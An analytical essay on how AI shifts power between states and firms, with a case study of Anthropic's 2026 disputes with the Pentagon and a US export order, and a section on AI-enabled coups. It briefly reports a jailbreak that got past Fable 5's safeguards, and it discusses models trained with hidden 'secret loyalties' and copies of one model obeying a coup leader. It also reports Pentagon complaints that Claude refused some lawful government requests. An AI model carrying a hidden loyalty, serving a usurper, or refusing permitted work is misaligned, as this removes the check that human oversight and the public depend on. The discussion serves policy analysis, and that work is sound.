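At most 243 people answered the questions about leverage. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report 362 responses, but 119 of those people completed only the first two sections, and the leverage questions were in the third. CFR recruited from its own members and from a network of foreign policy institutes. Of those who gave their details, 84 per cent were based in North America and 41 per cent were 65 or older.

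Age made a large difference to at least one answer. Overall, 46 per cent of respondents expected a few actors to keep control of the most advanced AI, while the rest expected it to spread to dozens. Only 32 per cent of those aged 65 and over expected concentration, compared with about 57 per cent of those aged 35 to 64, so most of a younger panel would have expected it.

The survey is good evidence of what people close to American foreign policy expect. Those expectations may themselves have effects, since officials who think AI firms will soon be powerful may be more willing to give way to them now. But the survey can't establish that power has already shifted. Brandt and Segal say it has, and point out that the heads of several AI companies joined world leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026. Their attendance shows that the companies had access, but not whether the executives changed what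 the governments agreed to.

Nobody will be able to score most of these forecasts in 2035 either, because the survey didn't define "more leverage". A better question would be, for example, how likely a G7 government is to withdraw a published AI rule before 2029 after a developer threatens to withhold its models. An assessor could then score the experts' answers against what happened and give more weight next time to those who were right.

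## When material resources decide the outcome

Even with separate entries for force, wealth and influence, an assessor has to decide which to rely on when they point in different directions. Realists such as Layne expect force and wealth to win nearly always. They are most likely to be right when these conditions hold:

- The material gap is large. A much stronger side can plan badly, have bad luck and still have enough left to win.
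- The stakes are high for the stronger side. It will then accept costs, including damage to its reputation, that it would not accept over something minor.
- There is little time. A minister can revoke a licence in an afternoon, whereas a lawsuit takes months and a change in public opinion can take years.
- The stronger side doesn't need the target's cooperation. An army can destroy a data centre without help from anyone who works there, but it can't get a better model out of the engineers that way.
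- Public attitudes have no route to the decision, because the people making it don't face voters, judges or colleagues who could stop them.

The last condition has a counterpart in research on when persuasion works. Kroenig, McAdam and Weber (2010), in *Taking Soft Power Seriously*, argue that a government using soft power must get its message to the target in a functioning marketplace of ideas, persuade the target to change its attitude on the issue, and ensure that the new attitude affects what happens. The campaign fails if any step does. If each step had a 60 per cent chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, the campaign would work about 22 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

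Kroenig and colleagues examined American efforts in the Iraq War, the war on terror and the promotion of democracy. They describe this as a check on whether their theory is plausible, and three cases involving one government can't establish much more. The theory is still useful for identifying which step failed. In Turkey in 2003, public opinion could readily affect the decision because deputies had to vote, but Washington had failed to persuade the public. In West Germany twenty years earlier, the public opposed the American missiles, but the government accepted them anyway.

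### How well resources predict winners

If material resources usually decide outcomes, a good measure of them should predict who wins. Beckley, whose net measure subtracts a country's burdens from its assets, uses a simple substitute for it:

score = GDP × GDP per person

Multiplying GDP by GDP per person lowers the score of a country whose large output mostly goes on feeding and governing a large population. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, China's GDP in 1870 was about 1.9 times Britain's, but Britain's GDP per person was six times China's. Beckley's score therefore puts Britain ahead by about three to one, which is much more consistent than GDP alone with Britain having won two Opium Wars by then. The fit is imperfect, because the same calculation for 1820 puts China ahead by about two to one, and Britain won the first of those wars in 1842.

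Beckley compared measures of power across two centuries of disputes and wars and found that this score picked more winners than GDP or the Composite Index of National Capability. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports that in his earlier research, democracy and Western culture seemed to go with military success but no longer explained it once he held GDP per person constant. Democracy even appeared to weaken countries militarily. The magazine calls the American defeat in Vietnam the most obvious counterexample to the link between wealth and military success.

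The standard measure of relative military power does far worse than these results might suggest. Scholars usually calculate a capability ratio from two countries' scores on the Composite Index:

ratio = A's score ÷ (A's score + B's score)

A country that scores 0.12 against an opponent's 0.04 has a ratio of 0.75 (0.12 divided by the combined 0.16). *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) found that this ratio is barely better than random guessing at predicting how militarised disputes end. The paper used machine learning to build a new measure from the same data, which was about ten times better at predicting the outcomes. When the new measure replaced the ratio in 18 earlier studies, the statistical models usually fitted better, including on data not used to fit them.

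The new measure's success shows that data on soldiers, steel and energy contain more information than their average does. Since it uses the same kinds of data as the old ratio, its success is not evidence that opinion or norms matter. A tenfold improvement on a very weak predictor may also leave a lot unexplained. For example, if the old ratio removed 2 per cent of the error in a forecast (an invented figure), the new measure would remove 20 per cent and leave 80.

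The record is poor partly because most militarised disputes end without a winner, and a measure can predict winners well but still be bad at predicting whether there will be one. Countries also choose their disputes. A government that expects to lose badly will often give way before anyone mobilises, so the case never appears in the data. The disputes that do appear tend to be those in which both sides thought they had a chance. An assessor who looks only at open confrontations will therefore tend to underestimate material power.

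### Why weaker sides win

A large advantage in material resources is not enough to decide who wins a war. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001) studied wars in which one side was materially much stronger. He found that the stronger side won 88 per cent of those that began between 1800 and 1849, but only 45 per cent of those between 1950 and 1998.

Arreguín-Toft explains this by the strategies the two sides used. When both sides fought in the same way, for example with regular armies in open battle, the weaker side won 23 per cent of the time. When they fought in different ways, as when guerrillas avoided battle with a regular army, it won 64 per cent. Two of the five conditions fail in a guerrilla war, because the weaker side gains time and the stronger side depends on villagers who can inform on the guerrillas or keep quiet.

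Andrew Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, argued that a great power fighting far from home can lose without ceasing to exist, while its opponent often can't. The great power's public may then tire of the war first. This fits Vietnam, where the United States lost despite winning most of the battles and having many times North Vietnam's wealth. Material resources are therefore a better guide to the outcome when the stronger side cares at least as much about winning as the weaker one.

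The article *Deficiency of Disparity* uses the Russo-Japanese War, Afghanistan and Ukraine to argue that broad measures of national power mispredict particular wars because they leave out military factors such as doctrine, readiness, geography and the ability to move forces to the battlefield. In 1904 Russia had a far bigger army than Japan, but had to supply the front over thousands of miles of single-track railway. That is a material explanation, and it would be careless to attribute every surprising defeat to morale or public opinion, or every victory to GDP.

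### The nuclear taboo

Countries with nuclear weapons have fought and even lost wars without using them. The United States used none in Korea, where it had an enormous nuclear advantage, or against North Vietnam, which had no nuclear weapons. Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), argues that American leaders came to see using these weapons as wrong, and that this restrained them when military calculation alone might not have.

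The best evidence comes from officials who disliked the restraint on using nuclear weapons. In 1953 the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that world opinion made it impossible to use an atomic bomb, and that the government should try to dissipate this feeling. Dulles had no reason to exaggerate the strength of a norm he wanted to get rid of. His complaint also shows one way opinion affected the decision, since he expected the United States to lose its allies' support if it used the bomb.

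Material reasons could also explain why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam. In Korea, American commanders had few good targets for atomic bombs and wanted to keep a limited stockpile for a war with the Soviet Union. In Vietnam, they had to consider how the Soviet Union or China might respond. Tannenwald accepts these reasons but argues that they are not enough by themselves. No one can test this directly, because we can't observe how the Vietnam War would have gone without the norm against using nuclear weapons.

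The public's attachment to the nuclear taboo may be weak. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would kill 100,000 civilians but spare 20,000 American soldiers. About 60 per cent approved of the strike. If the taboo restrains presidents, it probably does so more through officials, officers and allies than through voters. It is also mostly untested when the stakes are high, since no nuclear power has faced imminent conquest.

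### The Pentagon's demand and what each side could withhold

In Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, the five conditions held for some of the government's aims but not for others. The demand began as a general policy in January 2026, when Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic was then negotiating to supply Claude for GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to AI models.

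The Pentagon held that it must be free to use any technology it buys for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not decide how it operates. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), Anthropic thought that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without human involvement, and that mass surveillance threatened Americans' privacy. The Pentagon also objected to Claude's refusal of some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. Anthropic built a version called Claude Gov to handle more of this work, but kept its restrictions on fully autonomous attacks and mass surveillance.

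Anthropic could withhold its signature and its next models. It could not withdraw the copies of Claude the military already had. The government could withhold much more:

- the contract worth up to $200 million
- sales to every other federal agency
- the business of military contractors, many of which use AI for work unrelated to defence
- permission to serve foreign customers, through export controls

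If Hegseth had carried out his threat to invoke the Defense Production Act, Anthropic would have had no choice. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later pointed out that invoking the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, yet Hegseth labelled the company a threat days later, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

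### Penalties and court rulings

Anthropic refused on 26 February, a day before the deadline. On 27 February Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties on social media. Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* observes that Hegseth barred contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic "effective immediately" in his post, yet expected the company to keep serving the military for up to six months. On 4 March Anthropic received two letters, each designating it a supply chain risk under a different law. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days.

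The two laws explain much of what followed. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers adversaries who might sabotage or maliciously subvert military systems. Section 4713 of title 41 is broader, covering "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate how a system works. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, and sued in California on 9 March.

Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for its public statements and barred it from federal work without notice or a chance to respond. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she saw no meaningful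 threat to national security in Anthropic's products.

The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*. Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from the wider punishment, but it left the government free to choose its own suppliers, and Anthropic did not win the contract it wanted.

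On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the broader law. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao accepted that commanders could reasonably worry about software that might not perform a lawful task when they needed it. Under their reading of the law, the Pentagon didn't have to show that Anthropic meant harm. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended.

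The courts also explained the government's motive differently. Lin found that officials wanted to punish criticism, while the Washington majority found that they excluded Anthropic for refusing contract terms. An assessor who accepts Lin's finding would conclude that the government was using economic power to change what companies say, while one who accepts the majority's would conclude that it was using a buyer's ordinary power, backed by an unusually harsh label. Both findings could be partly correct, because the courts were examining different measures.

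Anthropic has asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, so the narrower exclusion could be reversed. By late November the company still had no new military contract.

### Where public reaction could enter

Opinion had few direct ways to influence the Pentagon's decision. Hegseth is an appointee, and the congressional elections were eight months away when the penalties began. Trade associations and people who work in AI filed briefs with Judge Lin in California, but it is hard to credit those briefs with the result, because Lin relied mainly on what officials had said and done.

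The norm that officials obey court orders, even when they control all the armed force, probably mattered more. The March injunction let agencies keep using Anthropic's existing tools while the case continued, according to Infostart's *Nemzetbiztonsági veszélyt jelent egy népszerű AI* (2026). Judge Lin had no troops to enforce it, so it helped Anthropic only because people inside the executive branch treated it as binding.

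### The order that shut off Fable 5

In June the government used a different power and got a much faster result. Days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, officials issued an export control order that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the order's arrival time as 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The company announced the same day that it would disable both models for every customer because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

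Officials did not explain their concern in detail. Anthropic understood that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round the model's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique, which turned up a few minor, known software flaws. It said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, but it still obeyed.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. By 27 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to trusted organisations that defend computer networks, but not to restore Fable 5 to anyone (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). The government lifted the remaining restrictions after Anthropic trained a better classifier, a filter that blocks dangerous requests. The Coffman Chronicle's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 Access After Trump Administration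 Drops AI Controls* reports that, according to Anthropic, the filter stops the behaviour in question more than 99 per cent of the time.

Dahl's M must be close to 1 for the behaviour "Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 from foreign users on 12 June", because the company had just launched the model, thought the concern exaggerated and would very probably not have withdrawn it that evening without the order. M is less certain for the new filter, since Anthropic might have added one anyway once it knew about the jailbreak. Cutting off American users went beyond what officials had asked for, so it is better evidence of how far the order's effects extended than of officials' power to get what they wanted.

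The order also affected foreign governments. The European Union, which had gained access to Mythos that same month, responded by calling for more technological sovereignty. The European Commission was already announcing steps to depend less on American and Asian suppliers. American control of an AI chokepoint therefore had an immediate effect, but each time the United States uses that control, it gives customers a reason to look for another supplier.

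### Coercion prevailed, or law and opinion limited it

On one reading, the state won through its coercive power. The Pentagon removed Claude, a federal court approved, and Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business. In June, a single order took Anthropic's best public model away from everyone, and the model returned with a stronger filter.

On the other reading, law and opinion stopped a government with overwhelming resources from getting what it first asked for. Anthropic kept its two restrictions. A court struck down both the ban on contractors and the government-wide ban, and officials kept talking to the company because they wanted its next model. Anthropic's wealth also helped, since a poorer company might have given in before August.

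Both readings are right about some of the behaviours at stake:

| What the government wanted | Whose cooperation it needed | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The military stops using Claude | Its own staff and contractors | The Washington court had upheld the exclusion |
| Contractors stop all business with Anthropic | Private companies, with the courts' consent | The California court had struck the ban down |
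| Anthropic accepts "all lawful uses" | Anthropic, which could lawfully refuse | Anthropic still refused |
| Foreign nationals lose Fable 5 | Anthropic, which could not lawfully refuse | Anthropic had complied at once, and access later returned |

The material gap was about the same in every row, so it can't explain the different outcomes. The government succeeded when it could act through its own staff or give a lawful order, and failed when it needed a signature or the consent of third parties who could go to court. Time also mattered. The June order took effect before a judge could have read a complaint about it, while the ban on contractors lasted long enough for a judge to rule on it.

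The courts complicate the second reading because they are part of the American state. One branch limited another, and a government without independent judges might have faced no obstacle. The case is therefore evidence about the executive's power in a country where officials usually obey courts, and it would be a mistake to use it to predict how a similar dispute would end in China.

### Hume on soldiers and opinion

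David Hume thought that every government, even the most brutal, depends on opinion. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), he found it surprising that a few people rule so many so easily. He argued that the governed are always stronger because they are more numerous, so "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". An Egyptian sultan or a Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, Hume wrote, but he had to lead his own guards like men, by their opinion.

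Hume used "opinion" broadly, to include beliefs that a government is useful and has a right to rule, as well as respect for property. A guard who stays loyal because he expects his wages has an opinion in Hume's sense, but the ruler's power over him is economic as this assessment defines it. Hume's argument therefore shows that rulers need willing helpers, but not whether rulers win them with money or through belief.

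Hume also makes resistance sound easier than it is. A million people who would rebel together may each stay at home for fear of being alone, and a ruler who can stop them from organising may need few guards. But guards sometimes refuse orders. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow put tanks on the streets, but the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. One refusal can fail if the ruler has replacements who will obey. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against protesters, and the Chinese leadership arrested him and sent the soldiers in under other officers.

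### If the guards are machines

Stead and Hobbs's worry about AI systems loyal to one person reverses Hume's argument. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this point in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). AI systems that do the fighting, surveillance and administration would not have to agree with the purpose of the work, so the governed would lose the advantage of their numbers.

They describe three dangers:

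- A head of state or company might replace staff with AI systems that openly obey only him.
- Someone involved in training might give a model a secret loyalty, which remains hidden while governments and armies adopt it.
- A small group might have sole access to the best systems for planning, persuasion or cyber attack.

None of these requires a fully automated army. Coups have often succeeded with a small part of the armed forces while the rest waited to see who would win.

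Replacing people with copies of one model can make a coup easier, because the copies may all decide alike. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, any one of whom can stop it by refusing, and each independently refuses with a probability of 20 per cent. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If ten copies of a model with the same 20 per cent chance of refusing replace them, and all the copies decide alike, the chance that all ten obey rises to 80 per cent. The model would have to refuse about 89 per cent of the time to give as much protection as the ten commanders.

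The numbers are invented, and General Xu's case shows that a single refusal may not be enough. Real officers also influence one another, so their decisions are not independent. But the calculation shows that variety among decision-makers offers protection, which a force loses when one model runs all of it. However, a model that its developers had reliably trained to refuse would protect a country better than ten hesitant commanders.

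Officers and politicians still choose the targets in the operations that AI firms support, and the American government in 2026 still depended on human officials to carry out its orders. The reversal of Hume's argument is therefore a forecast about what governments may automate.

### The people who build, supply and authorise

One reply to Davidson and colleagues is that a ruler who relies on AI systems still depends on other people, though different ones. Somebody has to make the chips, keep the power stations running and repair the machines. Many of these inputs come from foreign companies with few substitutes, as the figures on packaging and EUV machines show. If the ruler lost their cooperation, he would eventually lose his army.

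The word "eventually" weakens this reply, because suppliers mostly control future deliveries, as Anthropic does with its next model, and have little control over equipment already in use. A coup can be over in days and a stock of chips lasts for years, so suppliers are unlikely to stop a bad government from taking power, though they could make it poorer and weaker over time. Even this long-term dependence on suppliers will shrink if robots later do the repairs and run the power stations.

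People also have to authorise what AI systems do. Legislators provide the money, commanders approve the rules and judges can forbid a programme. This is a protection as long as the systems, or the people around them, respect those decisions. Lin's order worked because human officials recognised it. If AI systems had filled their posts and been instructed to follow the president in any conflict with a court, the same order might have had no effect. Authorisation therefore protects best before deployment, when legislators can still decide whose orders the systems must follow.

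### Values trained into the systems

Another reply is that AI soldiers need not obey every order. Developers already train models to refuse some requests, and Claude's refusals in government work show that this training can affect even a powerful customer. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models not to help with coups and to let independent auditors search for secret loyalties. They also want several parties to have access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has sole access.

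In the Anthropic dispute, the Pentagon cited Claude's refusals as part of its case that the model was unreliable, and two appeals judges accepted that unreliability of this sort can be a security risk. A commander who needs an answer cannot easily tell whether a model is refusing an unlawful order or wrongly refusing a lawful one. A government therefore has an honest reason to want fewer refusals, and a leader planning to seize power could give the same reason. Lin thought Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other opaque AI model, which suggests that the problem will remain whichever supplier the Pentagon chooses.

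Training also gives power to whoever controls it. If a model's values determine whom it obeys, the people who can change those values have the power that Hume attributed to the guards, and there may be very few of them. A developer could train a model to serve its own interests, or a government with a copy of the model could train the refusals out. Values protect the public only if no single person can change them secretly, which depends on laws, audits and staff willing to report what they see.

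Trained values also restrain a government only if other suppliers' models share them. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude, but a military with models from several developers already installed could switch within minutes from one that refused an order to one that obeyed. The Chinese leadership got around General Xu's refusal in much the same way, by turning to commanders who would obey. To judge how far trained values restrain a government, an assessor should give the same unlawful order to every model the government can use, since one obedient model may be enough to carry it out.
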